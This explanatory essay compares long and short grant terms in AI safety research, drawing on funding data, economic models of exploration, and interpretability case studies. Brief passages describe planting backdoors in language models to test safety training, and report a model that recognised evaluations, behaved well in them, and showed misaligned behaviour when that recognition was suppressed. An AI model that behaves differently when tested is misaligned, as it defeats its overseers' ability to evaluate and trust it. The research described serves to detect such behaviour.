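# Long grants and short funding cycles in AI safety research

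## How AI safety research is paid for, and how grants differ

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, either through misuse or by pursuing aims that nobody gave them. Philanthropists, governments and AI companies pay for it, in amounts ranging from a few thousand dollars for one person to $160 million for a new organisation. Researchers and funders disagree about which funding terms produce good work. Some think hard problems, especially theoretical ones, need money guaranteed for years with no set outputs. Others favour short grants and frequent review, and still others think the choice of recipients matters more than how long the money lasts. No study has compared long and short grants within AI safety, so the evidence has to come from other sciences, the history of AI and the records of particular programmes.

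### What the money buys

In *Math for AI Safety*, an invitation to mathematicians, Levine (2026) describes safe AI as legible, steerable and cooperative. A system is legible if people can understand how it represents concepts internally, steerable if they can change its behaviour in predictable ways, and cooperative if it deals with people and other AI systems in ways that turn out well for humanity.

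Much of the work towards these goals is experimental. For example, a researcher might plant a hidden "backdoor" behaviour in an existing language model, then check whether standard safety training catches or removes it. This example comes from the 2025 *Request for Proposals* for technical work from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which set out 21 research areas and a budget of roughly $40 million over five months. Experiments like this need engineers and computing time, and a small one can lead to a paper within months.

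Theoretical alignment research is mathematical or conceptual work on making AI systems pursue intended goals, without a product or application in mind. One of Levine's examples is FairBot, a program that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma and can read its opponent's source code. In this game, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots seem stuck, because each needs a proof about the other before it can cooperate.

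Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, solves the two programs' problem. If a formal system can prove the sentence "if statement S is provable, then S is true", then it can also prove S itself. Let S be "both FairBots cooperate". If a proof of S exists, each program will find a proof that the other cooperates and will cooperate too, which makes S true. The formal system can check that reasoning, so it can prove S, and the two programs do cooperate. This result required no trained model or data. Its practical value is harder to judge, because FairBot searches through proofs of unlimited length, and how long a search two realistic versions would need is an open problem, according to Levine.

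Theory was a small part of Open Philanthropy's 2025 call. Two of the 21 research areas came under "trust from first principles". One was estimating the probability of very rare misbehaviour from a model's internal structure, and the other was explaining why trained models generalise well in some cases and badly in others. Two more areas, conceptual work on AI risk and "moonshots" for aligning superintelligent systems, were among the three for which the funder set a high standard. Staff said the list leaned towards areas their evaluators knew. They also conceded that fundamental research often takes many years, even decades, to yield usable techniques.

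Theorists can now compete for more money. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* announced the funder's largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Resolution does theory and experiments side by side, so the two kinds of work are not cleanly separated. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) is more purely theoretical. Its founders, the cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan and the former OpenAI researcher Adam Tauman Kalai, want precise definitions of safety, mechanisms with provable guarantees, and proofs of what is impossible. They argue that testing can find failures but can never establish that a whole class of failures is absent.

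### Who pays

The sums below come from the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest in which many of the figures are best guesses. The exceptions are Coefficient's totals, which come from Coefficient itself, and the British figures, which are the planned budgets of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).

| Funder | Source of the money | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
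| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz | $351M | On track for over $1B |
| Longview Philanthropy | Donors whom it advises | Over $60M | About $350M |
| OpenAI Foundation | Its stake in OpenAI | None | About $250M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn | $35M | $20M–$40M |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10M | About $20M |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Donations | — | About $3M |
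| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Government | £66M (2025/26) | £60M (2026/27) |

Some of the 2026 figures are rough estimates. Longview's, for instance, is double what the organisation appears to have directed in the first half of the year. Even so, funding is clearly concentrated. Coefficient accounts for more than half of the roughly $1.8 billion in expected funding listed in the bulletin, a total that includes several smaller funders. It usually finds grantees through its own research rather than open applications, so its practices on grant length and renewal largely set those of the field.

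Individual researchers look to other funders. The Long-Term Future Fund makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals and new projects, though it is in a transitional period and warns of delays. Manifund is a public platform where individual "regrantors" use their own judgment to choose what to fund. By the bulletin's count, Manifund made 234 grants in 2025 and Coefficient made 226, but Coefficient gave more than sixty times as much money.

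AI companies pay for a large share of technical safety work through salaries to their own staff. They also give to outside researchers, often through the same channels as other funders. AISI reports that the backers of its Alignment Project, a fund of over £27 million, include the Canadian and Australian safety institutes, Schmidt Sciences, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* gives the company's share as $7.5 million, which is about a fifth of the fund. Each Alignment Project grant therefore has backing from public bodies in three countries, philanthropic funders and several AI developers.

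Much of the philanthropic money also rises and falls with the AI industry. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, linked the next wave of giving to two stock-market listings. Anthropic has since gone public. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked what would happen if the leading AI companies lost 80% of their value within two years, and suspected that a good deal of Tallinn's and Moskovitz's wealth depends on AI. One commenter reported an AI model's estimate of a 10% chance of such a crash, but would have guessed higher. A donor whose wealth is in AI shares may be unable to keep a three-year funding promise if the shares fall, unless the donor hands over all the money at the start.

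### Five ways in which grants differ

People speak of "long" and "short" grants as if length settled the rest. Five features are worth keeping apart.

A grant's duration is how long the money lasts. Its unit of selection is what the funder chooses to back, which can be a project, a person or an organisation. A project grant holds the recipient to a plan, whereas a person or an organisation funded directly can usually drop a failing idea and try another. General support is the least restrictive form, and an organisation may spend it on anything within its mission. A deliverable is an output the recipient promises, such as a paper, a tool or a milestone. The renewal rule sets the conditions for continued funding. Decision speed is the time from application to answer.

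A patient grant guarantees money for about three years or more, requires no set outputs, and can be renewed despite early failure. A short-cycle grant provides money for about a year or less, or continues only if results appear within that time. Many grants are neither, because funders mix these features freely.

For its Science of Trustworthy AI programme, for example, Schmidt Sciences invites proposals for projects lasting one to three years, with budgets of either up to $1 million or $1 million to more than $5 million. According to its *Science of Trustworthy AI Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), the foundation pays for large multi-year projects through a series of one-year gifts. The later gifts "are not assured" and depend on progress towards the goals in the team's proposal and annual report. One of the listed questions is whether a laboratory could then offer its postdocs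 only one-year contracts. The foundation replied that it can pay several years up front where a university has a real legal need for that, as under French law, but other laboratories bear the risk that later gifts won't come.

On paper, a three-year Schmidt award is closer to a short-cycle grant than to a long-term one. But the gift usually comes with a simple letter and less reporting than a conventional grant, and the team has wide freedom to spend it on students, software engineers, meetings or computing. How the yearly check feels in practice depends on how often Schmidt stops paying, which the published terms don't show.

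Small grants are not always decided faster than large ones. Coefficient approved an initial $10 million for Fields Medal winner Jacob Tsimerman's institute, which aims to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety, 12 days after the first conversation. Its $160 million grant to Resolution took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Of that sum, $108 million is a base and $52 million depends on hiring success and computing needs, so the public conditions concern growth rather than research findings. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit with hubs in San Francisco and Berlin, decides on grants of $30,000 to $100,000 about three months after the application deadline.

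A project can run for years and still have many milestones. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* gives priority to projects with "concrete milestones and deliverables in the next 1-3 years". Foresight expects that AI will soon be able to do most of the work that people do, and it wants something it can build, test or measure before then.

Fellowship funders choose individual researchers. AI2050, another Schmidt Sciences programme, chose 28 fellows in 2026 and will give them up to $16 million over three years (Kohlhaas, 2026, *Three SCS Faculty Members Named 2026 AI2050 Early Career Fellows*). An even split would give each about $570,000. The terms were less generous for the 2023 early-career fellows, who were offered up to $300,000 over two years. The funder still knows what work it is paying for, because each fellow has a described line of research. Andrea Bajcsy of Carnegie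 Mellon University will work on steering robots away from unsafe behaviour. Francis Bach of the French institute Inria plans an external audit layer that checks whether an AI system has enough evidence to act, according to ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers. Other fellows work on AI for scientific discovery, so only part of the $16 million funds narrowly defined safety research.

Some support comes as credits instead of money. In August 2026 the AI company Thinking Machines offered safety researchers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, its service for training models further, to support work on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The company also welcomes impossibility results about how durable a model's safeguards can be (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). But credits can't cover living expenses, and a theorist who works mainly with pen and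 paper has little use for them.

AISI's Alignment Project offered up to £1 million per project, far more than Foresight, but for a much shorter time. In *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance*, AISI tells applicants to budget for four to six months. The programme is closed to new applicants, and AISI says in *The Alignment Project* that a similar one in 2026 is unlikely.

The table sets these programmes side by side. A dash means that there is no comparable term to enter.

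| Programme | Size | Duration | Unit of selection | Deliverables | Renewal rule | Decision speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, large grants | $10M to $160M in recent cases | Two years for Redwood Research, three for Epoch AI | Organisation | Vary; part of Resolution's money depends on hiring and computing needs | Case by case | 12 days and six weeks in two cases |
| AI2050, as Kohlhaas describes it | Up to $16M for 28 fellows | Three years | Person, with a described line of research | Fellows share work at a yearly gathering | Extra money possible for collaboration and computing | — |
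| Schmidt Sciences, Science of Trustworthy AI | Up to $1M, or $1M to over $5M | One to three years | Project | Goals in the proposal; annual reports | Yearly, on reported progress | May deadline, summer answer |
| AISI, Alignment Project (closed) | Up to £1M | Four to six months | Project | — | — | — |
| Foresight Institute, nodes | Typically $30,000 to $100,000 | Milestones within one to three years | Project, with preference for teams that work at a hub | Concrete milestones favoured | — | About three months |
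| Thinking Machines, Tinker credits | Up to $50,000 in credits | One-off | Project | — | — | — |

AI2050 is the closest to a patient grant for individuals. Among organisations, Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI, has the longest grant in the table, at $68 million over three years. The same funder had already supported it for four years. Such long-running support can give an organisation much of the security of a patient grant, even if no single award meets the definition.

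### Patient grants and saving to give later

In philanthropy, "patient" also describes donors who invest their money now in order to give more away later. This is separate from grant length, which is the period a grant covers. A funder can give its money away soon in long grants, or wait and then make short ones.

Coefficient wants to give quickly because its leadership thinks AI that transforms society may arrive within a few years and expects new donors to enter the field. Organisations need time to hire and plan before they can use larger sums well, so Coefficient holds that "resources received today are worth more than resources arriving in two years". Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, also announced faster spending on global health, partly to prepare projects that future donors could expand. Giving quickly does not commit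 Coefficient to short grants. For example, it gave Epoch AI money early to spend over three years. A foundation that saves most of its wealth for the 2040s could still spend the rest on six-month projects.

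## The case for long grants without deliverables

Supporters of long grants argue that a researcher who must show results within a year has good reason to pick work that will probably produce them, even if another line of work could be worth far more. Guaranteeing several years of funding, with no promised outputs, removes that reason.

### Mario Capecchi's 1980 application

Supporters often cite the geneticist Mario Capecchi. In 1980 he asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund several projects, including one on gene targeting, which means changing a chosen gene in a living mammalian cell. His laboratory had spent several years studying the machinery in cells that can swap stretches of DNA with matching sequences. He hoped this machinery would replace a cell's original gene with an altered copy put into the cell.

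Scientists could already add DNA to mouse cells, but it landed in random places, so they were unlikely to hit a particular gene. The NIH's reviewers thought the new DNA was very unlikely to reach the matching sequence in the cell. According to the University of Utah, where Capecchi worked, they expected more from his other experiments.

The NIH funded the application for those other experiments, but Capecchi put almost all his effort into gene targeting anyway. In his own account, reproduced by the Good Science Project, which campaigns for changes in science funding, he called the decision a big gamble, because without strong data within four years his NIH money "would have come to an abrupt end". He got the data, and the response to his next application, in 1984, included the comment "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." In 2007 he shared the Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine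 with Martin Evans and Oliver Smithies (HHMI, 2007). By then he was an investigator supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private funder.

The NIH grant helped Capecchi because it lasted four years and, in practice, let him move money between projects. But its strict renewal rule meant that it was not a patient grant, and he succeeded under that rule. Supporters of patient grants can reply that he had unusual nerve. The DNA Learning Center's *Biography 41* suggests that the risk may have seemed slight to a man who had lived for years as a homeless child in wartime Italy. A more cautious scientist would have followed the reviewers' advice, and nobody would have known about the lost discovery.

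One success can't show how often such gambles succeed, though. People retell Capecchi's story because the experiment worked, and scientists who moved their money into a rejected project and got nothing from it are much harder to find.

### Manso's model of exploration

In *Motivating Innovation*, Manso (2011) worked out mathematically which payment terms would lead someone to try an untested approach. The paper is about companies and their managers, but the same analysis applies to a funder and a researcher.

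The model has two periods, each ending in success or failure. In each period the researcher can use a known approach (exploitation), try a new one (exploration), or do nothing. The new approach starts with a lower chance of success than the known one, but if it succeeds once, its expected chance of succeeding again rises above that of the known approach. The funder sees the results but can't see which approach the researcher used.

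This makes it hard to reward exploration directly. If the funder pays a bonus for success in the first period, the researcher will tend to choose the known approach, which is more likely to earn it. If the funder pays for failure instead, the researcher can collect the money by doing nothing.

Manso proposes delaying the reward. The funder pays nothing for an early success by itself but pays well for two successes in a row, since a repeated success is better evidence that the researcher has found something. The funder also pays for a success that follows a failure, so a researcher whose new idea fails still has a reason to work. Someone who fails and then succeeds therefore earns more than someone who succeeds and then fails.

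The cheapest contract sometimes includes a payment for early failure as well. Manso calls exploration "radical" if an early failure is stronger evidence that the researcher explored than two straight successes are. For example, suppose the known approach succeeds half the time, while the new one has a 0.3 chance of success in the first period and, if that succeeds, a 0.9 chance in the second. A first-period failure is then 1.4 times as likely under the new approach as under the known one (0.7 against 0.5), while two straight successes are only 1.08 times as likely (0.27 against 0.25). This exploration is therefore radical, and the funder's best contract may pay something for early failure. The later reward is still necessary, because without it the researcher would have no reason to do the work.

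All of this depends on a promise that lasts into the second period. Manso proved that a series of one-period contracts can never match the best long contract for exploration, though it works just as well for exploitation. Sometimes no series of short contracts will get the researcher to explore at all. With the chances just given, this happens whenever the new approach takes as much effort as the known one, assuming that a researcher who does nothing never succeeds.

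The model gives less support to the idea that funders should rarely cut anyone off. The threat of losing funding discourages idleness, but it also pushes people towards projects that are likely to succeed. Manso found that the threat can help or hinder exploration, depending on which effect is larger. For researchers who would work hard anyway, only the second effect remains, so the case for patience is strongest where funders can identify such people.

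In Manso's model, timely feedback on performance is also essential for exploration, because people need to know when to give up on a new idea. A funder can drop deliverables and still stay in contact with researchers, but a three-year grant during which nobody discusses the work would lack this feedback.

Ederer and Manso later tested this kind of contract in a laboratory experiment. Participants whose pay did not penalise early failure and rewarded long-term success explored more than participants on a fixed wage or ordinary performance pay, and were more likely to discover a new business strategy. A grant that pays the same whatever happens is a kind of fixed wage, so the experiment supports long grants that reward later success, for example with a renewal or a permanent post, over grants that don't.

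A business task in a laboratory is very different from years of work on a theorem. Closer evidence comes from working scientists. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) found that HHMI investigators produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate than similarly accomplished scientists on NIH grants.

### A worked example over several years

An invented example shows how a renewal rule can change a researcher's choice between a known approach and a new one. The chances of success are the same as before, but the grant can now last longer than two periods. The known approach has a 0.5 chance of succeeding each year. The new approach has a 0.3 chance in the first year. If it succeeds, its chance rises to 0.9 in each later year, and if it fails, the researcher returns to the known approach. The researcher wants as many successful years as possible.

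With three guaranteed years, the known approach yields 3 × 0.5 = 1.50 expected successes. The new approach yields 0.3 in the first year. In each later year, the researcher has a 0.3 chance of using a proven new approach and a 0.7 chance of having gone back to the known one, so the expected yield is (0.3 × 0.9) + (0.7 × 0.5) = 0.62. The three-year total for the new approach is 0.3 + 0.62 + 0.62 = 1.54, slightly better than the known approach.

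If the funder stops paying after the first failed year, the known approach yields 0.5 + 0.5² + 0.5³ = 0.88, and the new one yields 0.3 + (0.3 × 0.9) + (0.3 × 0.9²) = 0.81. The known approach is now the better choice, only because the renewal rule changed.

| Funding terms | Known approach | New approach |
|---|---|---|
| Two guaranteed years | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Three guaranteed years | 1.50 | 1.54 |
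| Five guaranteed years | 2.50 | 2.78 |
| Ten guaranteed years | 5.00 | 5.88 |
| Up to three years, ending at the first failure | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Up to three years, with a first-year failure forgiven | 1.25 | 1.34 |
| Up to four years, ending at the first failure | 0.94 | 1.03 |

The useful comparison is across each row. The totals under the strict rule are low partly because the funder stops paying, and the funder could use the money saved to support someone else.

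Trying the new approach lowers expected successes by 0.2 in the first year and raises them by 0.12 in each guaranteed year after that, so recovering the loss takes at least three guaranteed years in total. Longer guarantees also make less promising ideas worth trying. With two guaranteed years, a new approach needs at least a 0.36 chance of success in the first year to be worth trying, if the other numbers stay the same. That threshold falls to 0.28 with three years, 0.19 with five and 0.11 with ten.

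So far the researcher has counted only personal successes. Manso points out that a team should accept a larger early sacrifice than an individual, because every member can use what one of them discovers. Suppose a colleague will adopt the new approach in the second year if it works in the first. Over two guaranteed years, the pair can then expect 2.04 successes if one of them explores and 2.00 if neither does. A researcher who cares only about their own record will still choose the safe approach, so a funder who cares about the whole field has a reason to offer terms that make up for the personal loss from exploring.

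However, the result depends on the numbers chosen, since the margin at three years is only 0.04. Even the strict rule favours the new approach if funding can last four years, because a researcher who has found something good rarely fails afterwards. Over three years, forgiving a single first-year failure is enough to put the new approach ahead again. The example therefore supports forgiving early failure more than it supports any particular length of grant.

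### Whether restrictions change what scientists study

If funding terms steer researchers away from their best ideas, many scientists should want to change direction when the terms loosen. A survey of scientists funded by Fast Grants, a programme that gave rapid grants for Covid-19 research, provides some evidence of this. Marginal Revolution's *What we learned doing Fast Grants* reports that 78% said they would change their research programme "a lot" if they could spend their existing funding without constraints. The people who ran Fast Grants thought this figure was far too high, because it meant that some excellent scientists were not following the research plans they believed in.

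The survey sample was small, and all respondents had received money from the same programme. They were describing what they would do in a hypothetical situation, which often differs from what people do in a real one. Scientists also have an interest in looser grant terms, and changing a research programme doesn't always improve it.

The question was about restrictions on spending, which are separate from the length of a grant. A researcher could have full freedom for six months, or five guaranteed years tied to a fixed plan. The 78% figure therefore supports funding people or organisations rather than projects, and supports long grants only indirectly. In AI safety, it is most relevant to researchers on project grants, because those at organisations with general support may already have much of the freedom that the respondents wanted.

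Fifty-seven percent of the respondents said they spent over a quarter of their time on grant applications. If applying for three years of funding takes as long as applying for one, a three-year grant saves the recipient two applications and saves the funder the time needed to assess them.

The Fast Grants programme is better evidence for fast decisions than for long grants. Some 64% of respondents said the work would not have happened without their Fast Grant, and 32% said the grant sped up their work by a few months. The Yale team behind SalivaDirect, a successful Covid-19 spit test, received a grant after it could not get timely money from the university's own School of Public Health.

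### Why AI safety might need more patience than other fields

Capecchi worked on an unlikely idea, but he could test it by checking whether the chosen gene had changed. Much theoretical alignment research has no such test. Researchers disagree about which concepts a solution would use and even about which questions are worth asking. One critic of doctoral fellowships in the field argued that no journal, conference or body of professors was devoted to the core problems of alignment, so a student's publications could not show whether the student had made progress on them. The critic also objected to asking applicants for a technical specification of their research, since the point was to fund ideas that nobody could specify yet.

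A useful year in a field at this stage may consist mostly of finding out what doesn't work. TsviBT, in *All of TsviBT's Comments + Replies*, recommends looking for what a researcher's failed plans have in common and then working on the shared obstacle. This could help everyone who later attempts the problem, but it is hard to promise as a deliverable because a researcher can't easily name the obstacle before doing the work.

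Supporters also argue that deliverables favour whatever is easiest to measure and explain. AdamGleave, who has set up an AI safety laboratory, writes in *All of AdamGleave's Comments + Replies* that people who hire and fund researchers often have narrow interests and little time, while novel work takes a long time to understand. Researchers whose plans are easy to recognise as exciting are in a strong position, but more exploratory work can get very little support. On this account, funders may turn down work they would like if they had time to study it.

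Among 200 possible projects, 20 are in the top tenth for value. If value is unrelated to how easy a project is to explain, only about two of those 20 will also be in the top tenth for ease of explanation. A funder who requires both will pass over the other 18. The loss would be smaller if good researchers also tended to explain themselves well, and larger if companies had already taken up the ideas that were easiest to explain. Nobody has measured which is the case in AI safety.

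With short grants, funders also judge the work sooner. They often take several months to answer an application, so someone on a one-year grant must apply for the next one well before the first runs out, and may need something to show after about six months. At that point, a project that could produce a good result in month ten looks no better than one that will never produce anything.

This problem is worse for theory, which is often slow to produce results. If a line of work can't produce a visible result before its third year, a funder that renews grants yearly based on results will always end it, whether the idea is good or bad. The funder learns nothing about the idea from the review and may lose a successful project.

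TsviBT hoped that the field would put more effort into "decades-long plans", and complained that it kept postponing them on the assumption that advanced AI was about to arrive. TsviBT estimated only a 3% to 10% chance of artificial general intelligence within about 10 to 15 years. Someone who expects it much sooner can accept the rest of the argument and still have little use for a plan that takes decades.

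The lack of settled methods also weakens the case for long grants. In the worked example, the new approach is worthwhile only because the researcher can tell after a year whether it has worked. In Manso's model, an approach has a fixed but unknown rate of success, so the new approach's chance stays at 0.3 every year for a researcher who learns nothing along the way. If that researcher kept to it throughout a three-year grant, they could expect 0.90 successes, compared with 1.50 from the known approach. If theorists can't tell good work from bad, a long grant could keep them on a wrong approach for longer. Long grants for theory therefore need some way of judging work that doesn't depend on finished results.

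### Proposals for longer commitments

Some people in AI safety have tried to say where that judgement would come from. One online debate began with a plea for funders to give money to young researchers with ideas and ask no questions. The writer believed that thousands of talented people had decent ideas but no way to prove it. The writer feared that by the time these people had records good enough to win grants, they would have lost their sharpest years and the chance to influence how AI develops.

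Another participant proposed a more careful version of this. New researchers would get at least two years of support for an initial period of exploration, with fewer required outputs. Funders would choose them after they had been in occasional contact with a mentor for at least a year, and would give more weight to where their thinking was heading than to a finished research agenda. Funders could use the same kind of judgement to decide whether to continue support. A good criticism of existing ideas would count as much as a new proposal, because ruling out a large class of approaches can be more useful than making one more guess.

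Experienced alignment researchers, rather than professional grantmakers, would mainly make the decisions. One version would give each established researcher five "tokens", each paying for one person for two years, possibly with more to follow depending on how the mentoring went. The scheme's author also wanted funders to explicitly invite work outside the field's main approaches and offer it a way to continue after the first grant.

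Long grants paired with mentorship address the feedback problem better than unconditional money would. A mentor who follows a researcher's reasoning can notice that an idea has stalled before there is a paper to review, without making the next year's income depend on a result. This arrangement relies heavily on the mentors, who would need enough time to follow the work and the ability to recognise good thinking in a field where established researchers disagree about what that is.

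A two-year grant would also be shorter than a patient grant, and in the worked example two guaranteed years are not enough on their own to make the new approach worth trying. If a third year is possible and doesn't depend on results, the researcher must think it at least two-thirds likely before the new approach becomes the better choice, so a vague hint of renewal may not be enough. Another participant in the debate advised researchers to discount informal promises of future money, and to negotiate for two or three years of funding before making a large career change.

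One objector replied that funders had already supported many early-career researchers and that relatively little had come of it. But those grants were mostly short-term. Open Philanthropy staff explained that most awards from its career-transition programme lasted less than a year, apart from those for doctoral study, and that recipients should not expect a renewal. Poor results from such grants would cast doubt on whether money alone helps newcomers, but they would not show what the same people could have done with several years of secure funding and a mentor.

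## The case for short grants, milestones and frequent review

Supporters of short grants can accept that important research is often slow, but they doubt that funders can pick the right slow project at the start. They would rather give many people small grants first, then give larger ones to those who do well.

### Small first grants, with more for those who show promise

A funder can learn more from a year of someone's work than from their application. With a staged grant, the funder pays for a short first period, then decides whether to give more after seeing how the work went.

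In *Designing Scientific Grants*, Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser (2024) explain the advantage with a model by the economists Maurer and Scotchmer. Researchers in the model know how likely they are to have ideas worth funding in future, but the funder doesn't. A grant helps a researcher's career even if they do nothing with it, and doing the work takes effort. After each grant, the funder finds out whether the researcher did the work.

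The funder's best policy is to support every first-time applicant and then renew grants only for those who delivered. People who expect to have plenty of good ideas do the work to keep their funding, while those who expect few take one grant, deliver nothing and get no more. The funder ends up supporting the productive group without having to identify them in advance.

Let v be the value of a grant to the researcher, κ the cost of the effort, λ the chance of a fundable idea in each later period, and r the rate at which the researcher discounts the future. The researcher is better off doing the work if λ ≥ rκ/(v − κ). If grants last one year, a grant is worth twice the cost of the effort, and the discount rate is 10% a year, then a researcher with at least a 10% chance of a fundable idea each year will do the work.

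Now suppose each grant lasts five years, pays five times as much and takes five times the effort. The discount rate over five years is 61%, so the researcher needs a 61% chance of a fundable idea in each five-year period, or about 17% a year. Researchers with a yearly chance between 10% and 17% would work under annual renewal but not under the longer grant, because the next decision is too far away to motivate them.

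The threat of losing money is weaker in practice. As Carnehl and colleagues point out, researchers can apply to other funders, and no funder can observe perfectly whether someone worked. The second problem is serious in theoretical research, since a mathematician who thought hard for a year and got nowhere may have no more to show than one who did nothing.

Even if everyone works hard, a funder still has to find the best projects. *Fostering breakthrough technologies* (Vilkkumaa et al., 2015) models a funder that can review projects partway through and stop some of them. In this model, a funder that wants as many exceptional projects as possible should start many and abandon most of them later, while one that wants the highest total value should start fewer and give them long-term funding.

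Suppose a funder can pay for 30 researcher-years, and one project in ten is exceptional, but nobody can tell which from the applications. If the funder makes ten three-year grants, about one exceptional project will be completed. For the same total cost, the funder could make 20 one-year grants and continue the best five for two more years. About two of the 20 projects would be exceptional, and both would be completed if the review always recognised them. But only five projects would be completed instead of ten, so much of the ordinary useful work would be lost.

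Staging completes more exceptional projects than the long grants only if the first-year review is good enough to give each exceptional project a better than even chance of continuing. If the funder chose the five projects to continue at random, it would complete only half an exceptional project on average, fewer than with the long grants.

Vilkkumaa and colleagues found that the two aims conflict most when early evaluations are very uncertain but soon become more accurate. AI safety probably meets the first condition. Many experimental projects also meet the second, because a few months of work can show whether a method has any effect, but slow theoretical work often doesn't meet it.

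A policy of stopping projects also costs money. In *Risk-informed project selection for developing breakthrough technologies*, a master's thesis that extends the model, Parkkali (2024) attributes the loss of total value partly to the expense of evaluating so many projects and partly to the money spent on those the funder abandons. Parkkali compares the policy to "spray and pray" investing in venture capital. Parkkali also considers a funder that wants breakthroughs but needs something to show in the short term. Making money conditional on a review helped to control the risk of having no short-term results for large projects but not for small ones, which Parkkali attributes to the rigidity of the model. If the result carries over, staging would be more useful to a funder setting up a $100 million organisation than to one supporting individuals.

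The model also favours short grants that lead to long ones, so it supports short grants in general less than it may seem to. Vilkkumaa and co-author Ahti Salo summarised it in *Universities, Funding Systems, and the Renewal of the Industrial Knowledge Base*, from the Finnish economic research institute ETLA. They explain that projects that pass the review receive long-term funding, and that a funder that starts too many projects will have too little left for this. A programme that pays for six months and then closes bears the cost of exploring without getting the benefit. Vilkkumaa and Salo add that they ignored differences between fields in uncertainty and in how long the work takes, and alignment theory differs from experiments in these ways.

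José Luis Ricón, who writes the blog Nintil, made a more basic objection. The model assumes a fixed pool of projects waiting for money, but researchers design projects around what they expect funders to support. Someone whose best idea needs four years may never propose it to a funder that stops most projects after one. In the example above, if half of the exceptional projects were never proposed for this reason, even a perfect review would leave the funder with one completed exceptional project, the same as under long grants.

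How much this matters depends on what reviewers look for. Researchers have less reason to hide a slow idea if reviewers want to see clearer questions or a well-understood failure rather than a published result. Some will also do what Capecchi did and spend money granted for a safe project on the one they believe in. Nobody has measured how many AI safety researchers hold back ideas because of short grants.

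### Testing ideas against real systems

A researcher can work hard for a long time and learn little about the original problem. Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind concluded in late 2025 that this had happened to them in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain how a neural network's internal parts produce its behaviour. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, they announced that they had stopped aiming for a complete explanation and would judge their work by its success on concrete tasks.

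Their main example was the sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features, which researchers hope will match ideas that people understand. The team spent much of 2024 on these tools and measured progress by how closely the rewritten activity matched the original for a given number of active features. The scores improved, but the researchers couldn't say how good a score they needed or how a better score related to the tool's usefulness.

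They learned far more by trying to use it. They had predicted that a classifier built on these features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. Researchers also got poor results when they tried to make a model forget things. The tools did help people discover unexpected facts about a model, for instance that it represents internally whether it knows about a particular person or thing. The team decided that this didn't justify the field's effort, and moved most of its own effort elsewhere.

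The team now recommends "proxy tasks", which are tests on today's models that give real evidence of progress towards a larger safety goal if a method passes them. One came up when Anthropic was checking its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in the company's existing tests, but it had become good at recognising tests and behaving well in them. When researchers found the pattern of internal activity linked to this recognition and subtracted it, misaligned behaviour appeared about 8% of the time. In a talk on the change of direction, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda used the case to argue for simple methods, since this one had worked better than more complex ones.

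The DeepMind researchers still leave room for curiosity, but they put a time limit on it. Within two weeks, they try to get a good indication of whether a direction is working, and they drop it if they see no promising results. Someone who reaches the limit without finding a suitable task can extend it once. They accept that some work, such as designing new kinds of network, needs longer.

All this is good evidence for frequent review, but weaker evidence for short grants. The DeepMind researchers draw a salary, so they can drop an idea after two weeks and start on another the next day, but an independent researcher whose funder stops paying has to look for a job. A five-year grant with a mentor could include the same fortnightly check.

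One commenter on the post objected that asking how each project will reduce risk steers people away from the most important discoveries. The commenter argued that Newton and Darwin could not have said beforehand how their theories would change the world, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans likely to work within ten years. Another commenter replied that the great majority of progress comes from small improvements, and that these could reduce the risk from AI substantially without anyone first understanding intelligence.

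In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues anticipate something like the first objection and concede that it may be right. They want part of the field to continue doing open-ended science. But they think researchers already do too much of it because they enjoy it, and that many people stay too long with unproductive ideas. They think the hard part is "figuring out which ideas are the great ones", not persisting with them.

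A second reply, *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, warns about the risk of pursuing understanding and performance together. Studying a model's internals takes a lot of resources, and the results have to compete with less demanding methods that ignore the internals. The work that continues is then whatever outperformed those methods, whether or not it explained anything. The DeepMind team sees a related danger. A lie detector that catches only a model's open admissions could score perfectly on a test and miss deliberate deception.

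Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic takes a middle course, following its curiosity during a project and using a concrete task mainly as a check at the end. The DeepMind researchers consider the team unusually successful but doubt that most people could copy its approach.

Theorists have fewer tasks to choose from as milestones. A reviewer can check the proof that two FairBots cooperate, but that doesn't settle whether the result matters for real AI systems. A funder could ask for work that brings the result closer to real systems, such as an upper bound on how long a realistic FairBot would need to search for its proof. This would be a sensible milestone because the theory already exists. Such a milestone might only encourage a researcher who is still looking for the right concepts to settle for ones that are easy to test.

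### Research plans that go out of date

Sparse autoencoders also show how quickly a research plan can become outdated. By late 2025, Nanda and colleagues thought it was much easier to make an impact by studying reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. A three-year grant to improve sparse autoencoders that started in January 2024 would have had more than a year left when the team explained why it had moved on.

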